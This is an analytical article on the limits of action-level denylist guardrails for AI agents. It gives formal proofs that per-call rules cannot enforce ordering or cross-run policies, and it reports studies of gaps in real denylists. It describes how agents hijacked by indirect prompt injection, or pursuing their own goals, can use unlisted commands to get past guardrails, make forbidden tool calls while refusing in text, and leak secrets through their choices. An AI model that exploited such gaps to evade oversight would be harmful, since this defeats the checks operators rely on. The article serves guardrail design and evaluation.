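# Attack classes that a denylist of agent actions fails to cover

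## What an action-level guardrail checks

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools in a loop. It opens a file, searches a database, sends a message or runs a command, then uses the result to choose the next action. Because these actions change real accounts and machines, developers usually add a check before each one runs. An action-level guardrail is one such check. It examines a single proposed action and allows it, blocks it or refers it to someone else.

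Many such guardrails use a denylist, a set of rules naming actions to refuse. An action that the rules do not name either runs or goes on to other checks. Every denylist therefore has gaps, classes of harmful behaviour that its rules do not stop. Adding a rule closes some of these gaps, but others remain however many rules are added.

### From model output to tool call

A language model only produces text. The ordinary software around it, called the harness, turns some of that text into action. The developer gives the model a description of each tool, including its name and the arguments it accepts. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, called a tool call, containing the tool's name and a value for each argument. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this arrangement as a contract in which the model emits the request, the developer's code or Anthropic's servers run the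 operation, and the result returns to the conversation.

The guardrail checks each operation after the model requests it and before the harness runs it. At that point the harness has a complete description of the requested operation. If the guardrail refuses, the harness typically returns the refusal to the model as the result of the call, and the loop continues. The model may then give up, ask the user or propose something else, so a guardrail often has to check several attempts at the same goal.

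The check does not depend on the model's good behaviour. Anthropic stresses in the manual for its coding agent, Claude Code, that the harness enforces the permission rules. Instructions in the prompt influence what the model tries but not what the harness permits.

A prompt filter examines the user's request before the model starts, and an answer filter examines the final text before the user receives it. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review*, a guide for developers, explains that input checks run only for the first agent in a chain and output checks run only for the agent that writes the final answer. Neither check examines an email sent at step four of ten. OpenAI recommends placing validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

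A model can make a forbidden tool call and then refuse in its final answer, so a filter that checks only the answer can miss the action. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, tested for this in six frontier models of the time. They gave each model mock tools in regulated fields such as finance and pharmaceuticals, sent it jailbreak requests (requests worded to talk a model out of its refusals), and scored the tool calls separately from the final text. All six models sometimes made the forbidden call and then declined in the final answer. This happened 219 times even when the system prompt told the model to verify authorisation before calling any tool.

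*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five smaller models by taking harmful requests that a model had refused in plain chat and giving it matching requests with tools available. Depending on the model, between 10% and 52% of the refused requests led to an unsafe tool call. These rates probably reflect both the access to tools and a change in wording, because the versions with tools name specific tools and the chat versions do not. Still, a chat refusal is clearly a poor predictor of what a model does when it has tools. Being blocked does not seem to make models more cautious either. In Cartagena and Teixeira's tests, blocking forbidden calls had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted them.

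### Rules, classifiers and models as judges

*From Shield to Target* (Zhou, Wang et al., 2026) sorts guardrails by how they reach a verdict. A rule-based guardrail extracts fixed features from the proposed action, such as a keyword, a tool name or a permission, and checks them against conditions a person wrote in advance. A classifier is a trained model that gives the action a harm score, which the harness compares with a threshold. A model-based guardrail gives a general language model the whole situation, including the user's task, the earlier steps and the proposed action, and the model writes an analysis before giving a verdict.

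A denylist is rule-based. It runs quickly, takes little compute, and always gives the same verdict on the same call, so an administrator can read the list and know exactly what it blocks. Zhou and colleagues object that an action may be safe or unsafe depending on the task and on everything that came before it, and that fixed rules cannot account for this context. They regard model-based guardrails as the dominant approach in recent research. Commercial coding agents also use them, but in addition to rules.

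### The three lists

Terminal agents, which work mainly by running shell commands, commonly screen those commands with three lists, as *One Goal, Many Commands* (Chen and Lin, 2026) describes. The harness first checks a proposed command against the denylist and blocks it if it matches. Otherwise, the harness checks the allowlist, a set of rules naming actions that may run without further checks, such as reading a file with nothing confidential in it. A command that matches neither list falls into what the paper calls the ask-list and goes to an evaluator for a decision. Traditionally, the evaluator is the user, who is prompted to approve or reject the command.

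Products differ in how they combine these rules. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and a broad deny rule overrides a narrow allow rule. Docker's agent configuration checks deny rules, then allow rules, then ask rules. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, applies the strictest decision among all matching rules, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. Codex's rules govern commands that would run outside its sandbox, a closed-off environment with limited access to the machine.

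OpenCode, an open-source agent, departs furthest from the pattern. In OpenCode's *Permissions*, the last matching rule wins, so a later allow rule can undo an earlier deny rule unless an administrator has put the prohibition in a separate policy. OpenCode's base policy allows everything by default and requires approval only for reads of certain files that tend to hold passwords, so a user who adds no rules gets something close to a nearly empty denylist.

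### Why the denylist carries so much weight

The denylist is meant to stop the few commands that should never run, while a person reviews anything doubtful. Chen and Lin argue that in practice the person adds little, and they base this on a single figure, that users approve 93% of the requests they get. The figure comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which mentions it in passing as a sign of approval fatigue and does not explain how Anthropic measured it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a rate of 97%.

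A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that users are inattentive, because most requests concern harmless commands, as Anthropic grants, and an attentive user would approve nearly all of those too. Anthropic has better evidence on how often people stop a dangerous command. In a coding study with 1,053 paid testers, it replaced the text of one permission prompt partway through each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The share was about 17% early in a session and fell to about 5% after fifty or more earlier prompts. The true rate may be higher, since the testers were not working on their own code and had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for a product that replaces these prompts. But it would have to be several times higher for the ask-list to be a dependable barrier.

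Users also shrink the ask-list by widening the allowlist. Anthropic reports that about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and that many of these rules cover a whole programming language. OpenAI found that a sizable minority of users in its internal traffic allow every command beginning with "python". A Python program can delete, read or send anything that its user can, so such a rule lets through almost everything the denylist does not name.

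Vendors have recently begun to replace the human reviewer with a model. In August 2026 Anthropic made its version, "auto mode", the default for new Claude Code sessions on several plans, and OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a similar reviewer agent for Codex. The denylist matters less when such a reviewer works well, and Anthropic's blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in the study above. But the reviewer has not made deny rules redundant. Claude Code still applies them before the reviewer runs, and a model can err in ways that a fixed rule cannot.

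### What a deny rule is

Chen and Lin define a deny rule as a yes-or-no function of a command and its arguments:

$$r: C \times A^n \to \{\top, \bot\}$$

Here $C$ is the set of available commands, $A$ is the set of possible argument strings, and $n$ is the number of arguments. The value $\top$ means "block". A denylist $L$ is a set of such rules, and it blocks a command $c$ with arguments $a$ when at least one rule does:

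$$\bigvee_{r \in L} r(c, a) = \top$$

For example, one real project has a rule with the pattern `cat *.env*`. The command `cat` prints a file, `.env` files usually hold settings and passwords, and each asterisk matches any text. The rule returns $\top$ for `cat project.env` and $\bot$ for `cat notes.txt`.

The definition applies to any tool call, not only shell commands, if the tool's name replaces the command. Gupta and colleagues scored their experiment with twenty rules of this form, each a short Python function that takes a tool name and its arguments. One type fires when a required approval field is empty, and another fires when a sending tool is called with an unapproved outside recipient. Even these simple rules raised false alarms on 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs, depending on the model.

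Chen and Lin point out that a denylist rule matches the text of a command or call, while the action's effect depends on what happens when the machine runs it. They also point out that a denylist specifies only what is forbidden, so it protects only against the actions its writers thought to list.

Harnesses still compare text, but they process commands first, which makes them slightly less dependent on the exact wording. Claude Code splits a compound command into its parts and strips certain wrappers, such as a time limit, and Codex splits simple chains of commands. Anthropic tells users that a deny rule for a shell command "isn't a security boundary around the program".

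Third, the rule is stateless. Its only inputs are $c$ and $a$, so its verdict on the current action does not depend on the agent's earlier actions.

### An office agent with four rules

Suppose a small firm runs an agent with six tools for office work. `read_mail` returns messages from the inbox, `read_file` opens a document, `query_customers` searches the customer database, `fetch_url` retrieves a web page, `send_mail` sends a message, and `run_shell` runs a command on the office machine. The firm's administrator has written four deny rules.

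| Rule | What it inspects | When it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Recursive deletion | the command given to `run_shell` | the text matches a known command for deleting a folder and everything in it |
| Credential files | the path given to `read_file`; file names in a `run_shell` command | the name matches a list of files that hold passwords or keys |
| Blocked addresses | the recipients given to `send_mail` | a recipient is on the blocked list |
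| Blocked domains | the address given to `fetch_url`; addresses in a `run_shell` command | the domain is on the blocked list |

These rules are sensible, and a careful administrator might add no others. We assume that the harness applies them without error and runs any call they do not match. The second assumption is close to what happens in practice, because people tend to approve permission prompts.

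Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might propose a harmful action: it is overeager and goes beyond what the user wanted, it makes an honest mistake about what the action will affect, an attacker has hijacked it, or the model pursues a goal of its own. Attackers usually hijack an agent through indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in data the agent will read, such as an email, a web page or a file. The agent mistakes the hidden instructions for part of its task and follows them, using the user's tools and permissions.

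Chen and Lin design for the worst version of this, an attacker who dictates the agent's commands and knows the full denylist. It is realistic to assume the attacker knows the list, since many projects keep it in the same repository as their code. A deny rule returns the same verdict in all four cases, which is a strength because nobody has to work out the agent's motive to stop a listed action.

### Three kinds of gap

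Suppose the office agent, while trying to fix a slow machine, uses `run_shell` to switch off the system's activity log. No rule matches, because the administrator never thought about logs. A rule against this would be easy to write but hard to think of beforehand. The default policy for Anthropic's auto mode has more than twenty block rules, including rules against disabling logs and changing the agent's own permissions, neither of which the office's four rules cover.

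A different failure occurs when the agent empties a shared folder with a command the deletion rule doesn't list, or writes a small script that does it. The administrator foresaw the harm but listed only some of the actions that cause it. Chen and Lin found gaps of this sort in at least 69% of the 1,709 real denylists they tested. Longer lists help somewhat, but it is better to enforce the prohibition where the effect occurs, for instance by having the operating system protect the folder from every program. Anthropic likewise directs users to its sandbox when a restriction on files or network access has to hold.

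Telling these two apart requires knowing what a list is for, but few denylists come with a stated purpose. Chen and Lin infer the purpose by counting an operation as one the list is meant to block if the list blocks at least one command that performs it. By this test, the office list is meant to block deleting a folder but not switching off the log.

Suppose the agent looks up the firm's customers with `query_customers` and then uses `send_mail` to send their names and phone numbers to an address that is on no blocked list. Looking up customers and writing to people outside the firm are both part of its job. The harm comes from combining the two calls, which sends customer data to someone who has no right to it. The rule for `send_mail` receives the recipient, subject and body, which don't show where the body came from or whether the user wanted this person to have it, so no rule of this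 form can describe the harm. The administrator could block all mail to outside addresses, or all mail containing a phone number, but that would also stop much of the work the firm got the agent for. Cartagena and Teixeira acknowledge the same limit in their own per-call rules, which cannot catch a harmful sequence of calls that each look harmless.

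## What a rule about a single action cannot express

A rule that checks each call in isolation cannot enforce a policy about the order of calls. This can be proved without assuming anything about language models, attackers or the rule writer's skill. A monitor that keeps a record of earlier calls avoids this limit. But some policies cover several runs, and a complete record of the current run is not enough to enforce them.

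### The refund proof

A customer-service agent might have a `check_policy` tool, which looks up whether an order qualifies for a refund, and a `refund` tool, which pays the money back. The company permits a refund only after a policy check. *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo, 2026) gives this policy as one that a guard without memory fails to enforce "by construction".

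Write $c$ for the policy check and $f$ for the refund of a particular order, and compare two traces:

$$t_1 = (c, f) \qquad t_2 = (f)$$

The trace $t_1$ complies with the policy and $t_2$ violates it. Let $g$ be any stateless rule, with $\top$ again meaning "block". In both traces the rule receives the same refund call $f$, with the same name and arguments, so it returns the same verdict $g(f)$. If $g(f) = \top$, the rule blocks the refund in $t_1$, which the company permits. If $g(f) = \bot$, it allows the refund in $t_2$, which the company forbids.

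Adding rules doesn't help, because a whole denylist is still a function of a single call and fails in the same way as one rule. The same is true if $g$ is a trained classifier or a frontier model acting as judge, provided it receives only the call. Randomness doesn't help either, because a rule that blocks $f$ with probability $p$ does so in both traces, so it stops permitted refunds at the same rate as it catches forbidden ones.

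The proof requires the two refund calls to be identical, but a company could make them differ by having `check_policy` return a signed approval code and requiring `refund` to carry that code as an argument. A stateless rule can verify a signature, so it could tell the two calls apart. This works because the arguments now contain part of the history. It doesn't work for a limit on the number of refunds, because an agent can present a genuine code twice unless something records which codes it has used, and a stateless rule can't keep that record.

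Xiao and colleagues list three more policies with the same structure. Nobody may change a file after an anti-money-laundering check, an agent may make at most two transfers, and an agent that has read untrusted content needs fresh confirmation before it sends anything. For each of the four policies, they built a violating trace in which every call also occurs in some compliant trace. Their monitor, which keeps a history, caught all four violations, but four hand-built traces only illustrate the proof and don't measure anything. *LEANGUARD* (2026) adds a case that needs no attacker. A change may happen at most once, even if the agent retries after an uncertain response, and the retry is the same call as the original.

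### Why an allowlist has the same gap

An obvious response to the weaknesses of denylists is to use an allowlist, so that the harness runs only the listed actions and blocks the rest. This closes the gaps left by an incomplete denylist. If the office agent tries to empty the shared folder with a command that nobody anticipated, the harness blocks it.

An allowlist does not close the refund gap, because it is also a function of a single call. Let $g(x) = \top$ when the call $x$ is missing from the allowlist and $g(x) = \bot$ when it is present, and the same proof applies. The company can either list `refund`, which lets the agent pay refunds without a check, or leave it off, which prevents the agent from ever paying one.

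Combining deny, allow and ask lists changes little, because a harness that applies them in a fixed order still decides from the call alone. It therefore refers both refunds to a person or neither. The person may be able to tell the refunds apart, but only by knowing whether the check took place, which the call does not show.

*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) defines a policy as a function of the agent's identity, its path so far, the proposed next action and the state of the organisation. Under this definition, allowlists and denylists are both examples of static access control, the special case that ignores the path.

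### Monitors with memory

To enforce the refund policy, a monitor has to store one bit, which records whether the check has happened. Fred Schneider described monitors of this kind in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), using the example of a policy that a program may not send messages after it has read a file. His monitor starts in a "no file read" state and moves to a "file read" state at the first read. The second state has no transition for sending, so if the program tries to send a message, the monitor halts it. Recent temporal monitors for agents, including the one that Xiao and colleagues built, extend this design.

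Schneider wanted to know which policies such a mechanism can enforce. He considered every mechanism that watches the steps of a run and stops the run when the next step would break the policy, a class that includes firewalls and the security kernels of operating systems. He proved that these mechanisms can enforce a policy only if it meets three conditions. One is that the policy must judge each run separately. If $\Pi$ is the set of runs a system can produce, the policy $P$ must have the form

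$$P(\Pi) \iff \forall \sigma \in \Pi : \hat{P}(\sigma)$$

where $\hat{P}$ is a test on a single run $\sigma$. In addition, no later step may repair a violation, and every violation must show itself after finitely many steps. Policies that meet all three conditions are called safety properties, in a technical sense of "safety": they say that some bad thing never happens.

Access control and the refund policy meet the conditions, but a requirement that the agent eventually do something does not. If the office agent has to answer every complaint, an unanswered complaint isn't a violation while the run continues, because the agent may still answer it. In Schneider's example, a monitor can stop a seller who has taken payment from doing anything other than deliver, but it can't make the seller deliver. A guardrail that can only block actions therefore can't prevent harm by omission. Xiao and colleagues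 face the same problem with a rule that every refund needs a confirmation message, and they handle it by reminding the agent of the obligation and checking again when the session ends.

Schneider's result sets an upper limit on what monitors can enforce. A real monitor reaches that limit only if it can stop the program, the program cannot tamper with it, and it receives every relevant step. Schneider notes that his file-reading policy works only if the definition of "send" includes every way of sending a message, some of which may lie deep inside the system. So a rule with memory can still have the incomplete enumeration that Chen and Lin measured in denylists.

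### Policies about several runs

Schneider's standard example of a policy that fails the first condition is an information-flow policy, which restricts what people can infer from a system's behaviour. Whether a secret influenced the output of one run depends partly on what the output would have been in other possible runs.

In *Hyperproperties*, Clarkson and Schneider (2009) gave such policies their name. An ordinary policy is a set of permitted runs, and a system satisfies it if every run the system can produce is in the set. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted sets of runs, and a system satisfies it if the set of all its possible runs is one of those sets. They compare a system that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit with a system that always outputs the secret bit. The first system's possible outputs do not depend on the secret, while the second leaks it every time. Yet every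 run of the second system is also a possible run of the first, so inspecting a single run of the second cannot distinguish it from the first.

In another example from Clarkson and Schneider, a system has split a secret into $k$ shares, and anyone who collects all of them can rebuild it. The policy forbids the system from ever outputting all $k$ shares across its runs. Each run might output only one share and look harmless. Clarkson and Schneider call a policy $k$-safety if at most $k$ runs are enough to demonstrate any violation.

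The shares are easier for a guardrail to stop than the leaked bit. The runs that give away the shares all happen, so a log covering every run would join them into one long trace, and a monitor with memory could stop the last share. The run that would expose the leaked bit is one in which the secret had a different value, and that run may never happen. Clarkson and Schneider prove that any $k$-safety policy on a system is equivalent to an ordinary safety property of $k$ copies of the system running side by side. A tester who can run an agent twice on chosen inputs can therefore look for such leaks, but a guardrail in live use normally has only one run to check.

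### "Local Allow, Global Deny"

*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) applies this theory to the authorisation of agents. Its example is a scheduling assistant that may tell outsiders when its user is free or busy but not why. If a particular busy slot holds an ordinary meeting, the assistant offers slot 10. If it holds a confidential interview, the assistant offers slot 11. Both slots are free in either case, and the assistant has permission for every step (reading the calendar, working out the free slots, sending the proposal). But its choice depends on why the user is busy, which it has no permission to reveal.

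To state the policy, Pandey and colleagues describe each run $t$ by three things. $\mathrm{low}(t)$ is the declared task and other non-sensitive input, $\mathrm{hi}(t)$ is the sensitive context the agent can read, and $\mathrm{obs}(t)$ is what the agent discloses. The function $D$ picks out the part of the sensitive context that the task authorises, here whether each slot is free. The function $\alpha$ picks out the parts of the disclosure that matter, such as the slots offered and the recipient. A set of runs $S$ complies when, for all $t$ and $t'$ in $S$:

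$$\mathrm{low}(t) = \mathrm{low}(t') \;\wedge\; D(\mathrm{hi}(t)) = D(\mathrm{hi}(t')) \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t)) = \alpha(\mathrm{obs}(t'))$$

In words, if two runs have the same task and the same authorised information, they must disclose the same thing.

The central theorem is that a monitor which judges one run at a time, and never raises a false alarm, detects no violation of this policy. A set containing a single run $t$ always complies, because the only pair to compare is $t$ with itself, and $t$ discloses the same thing as itself. Any alarm on a single run is therefore false, so a monitor with no false alarms can raise no alarms at all. The theorem applies not just to stateless rules but also to a monitor with a complete log of the run, unlimited computing power and any model as judge.

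Violations are possible only if the authorised information leaves the agent some choice about what to disclose. Pandey and colleagues call this condition "residual-nondegenerate". If a firm required the assistant always to offer the earliest free slot, and enforced this with an ordinary check, the assistant would have no choice through which to convey the secret. A designer can therefore sometimes remove the problem by narrowing the task.

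The theorem depends heavily on its definition of a false alarm. Suppose the assistant wrote in its reasoning that it was avoiding slot 10 because of the interview. A monitor that read this would have good evidence of a leak from a single run, but the alarm would still count as false under the theorem, since any single run complies by definition. A companion theorem about agents that behave randomly is more informative. It assumes the monitor has the task, the authorised information and the disclosure from one run, but not the hidden reason or any runs from other contexts. Any such observation could have come from either a harmless agent or a leaking one, so whatever the monitor decides is wrong for one of them. Comparing runs of random agents gives statistical evidence but not certainty, because a harmless agent may also offer different slots by chance.

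Pandey and colleagues then gave the scheduling example to nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They wrote ten versions of the scenario, varying the slots, the hidden reason and the wording, and ran each three times. Each model first judged each action in isolation. Eight never blocked a step in 30 trials. The ninth, Kimi K2.6, blocked a step in three trials, but it also blocked one in a harmless control, so it was probably just being cautious. In every trial, all nine blocked an openly harmful step, an injected instruction to forward data to an outsider. When the models saw both runs together, eight flagged the leak in all 30 trials and Llama 4 Maverick flagged it in 17.

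The models missed the leak when judging single actions, as expected from the theorem. The more useful finding is that most current models recognise the leak once they have the right information. But the evidence for this is narrow. The ten versions share one pattern, the repetitions mainly test stability, and Pandey and colleagues don't report a false-alarm rate for harmless pairs of runs. That rate matters because a harmless tie-break can also make two runs differ.

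They also surveyed six guardrail designs, from per-tool approval to systems that track the flow of data, and found none that compares runs. They based this on the published designs and did not run the software. They see three options for a designer who wants to detect such leaks: accept false alarms, audit the agent offline with paired test runs, or compare runs during operation. To prevent the leaks, a designer could give the part of the agent that writes the proposal only the free and busy times. The reasons then can't affect the proposal, but the agent also loses any legitimate use of them.

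### What a check needs to know

Pandey and colleagues rank monitors on nine levels, each with access to more information than the one below. The table applies the same idea to the gaps in the office agent's rules. Each row lists a kind of information, a case that depends on it, and where a check could get it.

| Information needed | Office-agent case | Possible source |
|---|---|---|
| Surface form | The agent calls `read_file` on a password file that the denylist names. | The call itself |
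| Effect | The agent uses `run_shell` to start an old clean-up script, which deletes this year's invoices. | The operating system, or a trial run in a sandbox |
| Provenance of arguments | The agent uses `send_mail` to send a contract to an address it copied from a stranger's email instead of the customer database. | Labels that stay with data as it moves between tools |
| Earlier actions | The agent sends a price quote without first opening the current price list, as the firm requires. | A log of the run |
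| Facts outside the agent's view | A stranger writes that he is a customer's new accountant and asks for her invoices. The claim is false, and the agent sends them. | The customer, through a channel the stranger doesn't control |
| Other runs and agents | Ten separate runs each send a tenth of the customer list to the same outside address. | A log that covers all runs and agents, or paired test runs |

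A stateless rule has only the information in the first row, but some cases need more than one kind of information. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the examples of a transfer that is dangerous because of where the payee came from and a deletion that is dangerous because nobody approved it. Information-flow control, which labels data by secrecy and trust, can identify the payee's origin, and a log can show whether anyone approved the deletion.

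Even a perfect log would show only that the false accountant made his claim, not whether it was true. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes customer-service agents that act on such unverified claims. The tools in its benchmarks accept any well-formed call, so the forbidden action succeeds and no error appears in the trace. *LEANGUARD* does not accept text in tool outputs as evidence, and it has the customer confirm certain actions on a trusted screen. Even monitors with memory often don't use such outside facts. For one benchmark, Xiao and colleagues wrote 37 rules that depend only on tool names, arguments and the order of calls, and left out the rules that needed facts from the company's database.

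### AARM's four categories

*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (Errico, 2026) proposes an open specification for systems that check an agent's actions before they run. It sorts actions by how much information about the session is needed to check them, including the user's original request, the agent's earlier actions and the data the agent has read.

The system always blocks forbidden actions, such as deleting a production database. For these, Errico concedes, "Static policy evaluation suffices; no context is required." Context-dependent deny covers actions that the policy permits but the session makes suspicious, such as emailing an outsider right after reading customers' personal data. Context-dependent allow covers actions that the policy would normally refuse but the user has plainly asked for, such as cleaning up test data. Context-dependent defer covers cases that the available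 information can't settle. If an agent starts replacing credentials outside the usual maintenance window, for example, the system suspends the action until it has more information or a person has reviewed it.

Denylists are therefore appropriate for some actions, but this concession has two limits. First, a rule against a forbidden action may need no history, but it still has to recognise the action. Errico's sample rule searches a database query for the words "DROP DATABASE", so it depends on surface form as much as any rule in a coding project does. Second, fewer actions are forbidden regardless of context than a typical denylist suggests. The office agent has a rule against deleting whole folders, but an employee may ask it to delete an abandoned project. In Errico's terms that deletion is a context-dependent allow, so the denylist already blocks too much.

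Adding context doesn't remove this problem either. Another of Errico's sample rules denies any email to an outside address once the session has accessed personal data. That rule would stop the office agent from mailing the customer list to a stranger, but also from answering a customer whose order it had just looked up. AARM is a specification without experiments, so it doesn't report how often its categories would lead to the right decision.

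### How often, and at what price

The proofs show that certain violations are possible and that certain checks can't single them out, but not how often agents commit them. The few measurements in *Local Allow, Global Deny* vary widely by model. In one experiment, an agent could share parts of a calendar. Each disclosure was permissible by itself, but the user had consented to only a limited total. An agent built on Qwen3-30B exceeded that total in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, the agent still exceeded it in 20 of 60 runs, which is no measurable improvement. With a guard that kept a running total, there were no violations, and the guard blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. An agent built on Gemma 4 never exceeded the limit, even without a guard.

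On the scheduling task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed no leak in 80 runs, which puts the true rate for that set-up below about 4% with 95% confidence. Pandey and colleagues at first found what looked like a significant leak, but when they read the raw outputs, they saw that the assistant had offered the same slots in both conditions and that their software had counted an irrelevant difference in wording. All these tasks are synthetic, so the rates are weak evidence about agents in ordinary use. But they suggest that a firm may see no violations for a long time because its model behaves well, then see them after switching models, even with the same guardrail.

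The proofs also allow a designer to block more than necessary. Schneider notes that a stricter policy still enforces the intended one but stops some compliant runs, and that in the extreme case a policy could forbid every run. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on the work. A shop that pays few refunds could block the `refund` tool entirely and have an employee handle each case, with very little lost. The office agent would lose more if `send_mail` were blocked.

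Some over-blocking is avoidable. On a customer-service benchmark, Xiao and colleagues found that a language model judging each call against the written procedure blocked 98% of forbidden tasks but let the agent complete only 24% of permitted ones. Their monitor with memory also blocked 98% of forbidden tasks, but let the agent complete 90% of permitted ones. The procedures in that benchmark mostly depend on facts that a log contains. When the deciding fact is not in the log, as with the false accountant, a firm must either obtain it or choose between blocking some permitted actions and allowing some forbidden ones.

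## Measurements of denylists in real projects

A denylist could in principle enforce some prohibitions, such as "never delete this folder", because they don't depend on earlier calls or other runs. It would have to cover every command that can delete the folder, however the command is worded. Chen and Lin measured how often real denylists have this kind of coverage and found that most don't.

### The lists and the seven operations

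Chen and Lin searched GitHub for projects whose settings include a denylist for Claude Code, Codex or OpenCode. They found 24,453 for Claude Code, 1,253 for OpenCode and 142 for Codex. Deny rules were still an experimental feature in Codex. To limit the running time, they sampled 1,000 of the Claude Code projects at random. Their final dataset has 1,709 denylists with 13,332 rules, or about eight per list on average.

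Most of these projects are obscure, and 1,629 of the 1,709 have fewer than 100 stars on GitHub. The results therefore describe the lists of individual users and small teams better than those of large companies, which often keep their code private.

To compare commands regardless of their wording, the study defines an operation as a change in the state of the machine. Two commands perform the same operation if they leave the machine in the same state. The study covers seven file operations: displaying, writing to, creating, deleting and copying a file, changing its permissions, and changing its owner. It leaves out network operations because testing them would require simulated servers.

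A list *fully blocks* an operation when it blocks every command on the machine that performs it, and *incompletely blocks* the operation when it blocks at least one of those commands but not all. (The formula for "fully blocked" appears to have a misplaced negation, but the paper's wording is clear.) For each operation, the study counts only the lists that block at least one such command.

This rule can misidentify what a denylist's author meant to forbid. Suppose the office administrator bans Python because badly written scripts keep slowing the machine down. Python can also display files, so Chen and Lin would probably assume the list was meant to stop file reading and count it as incomplete, because many other commands display files. They argue that denylist authors avoid blocking more than they need to, since a broad list gets in the way of ordinary work. That is plausible, but Chen and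 Lin didn't interview any denylist authors, so they can't say how many lists they misread. Such errors would inflate the measured share of incomplete lists.

### Testing commands by their effects

A Linux machine has too many commands for a person to study every manual. Chen and Lin built ShellSieve, a pipeline that uses a language model to suggest what each command can do and a sandbox to confirm it.

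The model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, receives a command's manual, its help text and its entry, if any, in a public catalogue of programs that attackers misuse. It proposes which of the seven operations the command can perform, and with what arguments. The command must perform the operation without help from a second command.

ShellSieve then runs the proposal in the sandbox and checks for the effect. It tests for reading by planting a file containing a random token and checking whether the token appears in the output. It tests for deletion by checking whether a planted file is gone. It tests for a change of permissions by starting from a setting that differs from the target, so a command that does nothing fails the test. After a failure, ShellSieve gives the model the error message, and the model can correct its proposal up to five times.

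The commands on each denylist go through the same steps to identify which operations the list blocks. ShellSieve records a gap when an unlisted command performs an operation that the list blocks for another command. The full evaluation took three hours and cost $25 in model fees.

Language models sometimes invent options that a command doesn't have. ShellSieve discards these because they have no effect in the sandbox. It can't catch the opposite error, where the model overlooks something a command can do, so Chen and Lin regard their results as a lower bound. That is right for the number of commands that get past a given list, but it may not be right for the share of lists that are incomplete, because it is uncertain what list authors intended.

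All the tests ran on one image of Debian, a version of Linux, with its standard tools. A developer's laptop usually has many more programs installed, and some of them would add gaps in a denylist's coverage. None of the tests ran on macOS or Windows.

### How many lists have gaps

Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists that target a given operation block it incompletely, depending on the operation. Each percentage is a share of the lists that target that operation, not of all 1,709 lists.

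The rate stays above 44.4% whether a project has few stars or many, and above 46.2% for each of the three agents. Projects with at least 1,000 stars have the lowest rate for four of the seven operations, which might mean popular projects have better lists. But the dataset contains only 11 such projects, so a single list can change their rate by nine percentage points or more.

Professional developers also miss commands. Claude Code's auto mode has a built-in list of programs that can run arbitrary code, such as language interpreters and shells. Auto mode sends commands that run these programs to its reviewing model even when the user has written an allow rule for them. Chen and Lin found a standard program that can run arbitrary code but isn't on the list, and reported it to Anthropic. The omission is less serious than a missing deny rule, because the program escapes review only if the user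 has allowed it.

The security firm Adversa AI found gaps in the command filters of 10 of the 11 open-source agents it examined, according to SC Media's *Shell injection flaw found in 10 of 11 open-source AI agents* (2026).

Chen and Lin count a denylist as incomplete if it misses even one obscure command, just like a list that covers one command and misses two hundred. This is the right test for the attacker they assume, who knows the list and can choose any command. It is much less informative about an agent that makes an honest mistake, because that agent will probably write the most common form of the command. The study also has no data on how often attackers or agents have used the gaps, so its figures do not measure how often denylists fail in use.

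### Why authors leave commands out

Chen and Lin tested three explanations for why denylists omit commands: their authors don't know the commands, leave them off on purpose because they're useful, or know them but not everything they can do. The remedy depends on the explanation. A tool can supply names that an author didn't know, but it can't help an author who left a command out because the agent needs it.

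To test whether denylist authors miss little-known commands, the paper ranks commands by Debian's popularity statistics and estimates how the chance of getting past at least one list changes with rank. Less popular commands were more likely to get past, most clearly for reading, writing and creating files. The paper contradicts itself on deletion. One sentence reports almost no relation with popularity, and another reports that the probability rises as popularity falls for all seven operations. The general pattern supports the idea that authors leave out commands they don't know, but doesn't prove it. An author may also leave out a rare command they know because the agent seems unlikely to use it.

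The test of the explanation about useful commands compared 35 commands that perform several of the seven operations with 109 that perform only one. The median multi-purpose command got past 664 lists, and the median single-purpose command got past 281. A difference this large is unlikely to arise by chance ($p = 0.006$), though the effect size of 0.30 is small on the paper's scale.

Chen and Lin treat this as support for the idea that denylist authors deliberately leave such commands usable. But they add up each command's gaps over all seven operations, so a command that can both read and copy files has two ways to get past a list, while one that only reads has one. Some difference would appear even if denylist authors picked commands at random. The result does show that multi-purpose commands are a large part of the problem, whether or not the gaps are deliberate.

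The third test used TLDR pages, volunteers' short summaries of each command's most common uses. If people who write denylists mainly overlook hidden abilities, commands whose summary doesn't mention the operation should get past the lists more often. Instead, 40.1% of commands whose summary mentions the operation got past a list, compared with 5.7% of the others. For reading alone, the figures were 45.0% and 15.3%. Chen and Lin reject hidden abilities as the main explanation and conclude that most of the missed commands have well-documented abilities.

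That conclusion is too strong. Most commands whose summary doesn't mention deletion can't delete anything, so few of them could be gaps, whatever authors know. The percentages also don't show which group contains more gaps in total. If 100 commands had a summary that mentions reading and 500 did not, the rates above would give 45 gaps in the first group and about 77 in the second. A better test would include only commands that can perform the operation and measure whether lists omit those with hidden abilities more often.

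### The cost of completing a list

Chen and Lin also counted how many commands an author would have to add to fully block an operation.

| Operation | Fewest | Average | Most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Display a file | 200 | 217 | 222 |
| Write to a file | 5 | 97 | 106 |
| Create a file | 63 | 98 | 180 |
| Delete a file | 38 | 54 | 58 |
| Copy a file | 27 | 39 | 40 |
| Change permissions | 1 | 3 | 13 |
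| Change owner | 7 | 11 | 12 |

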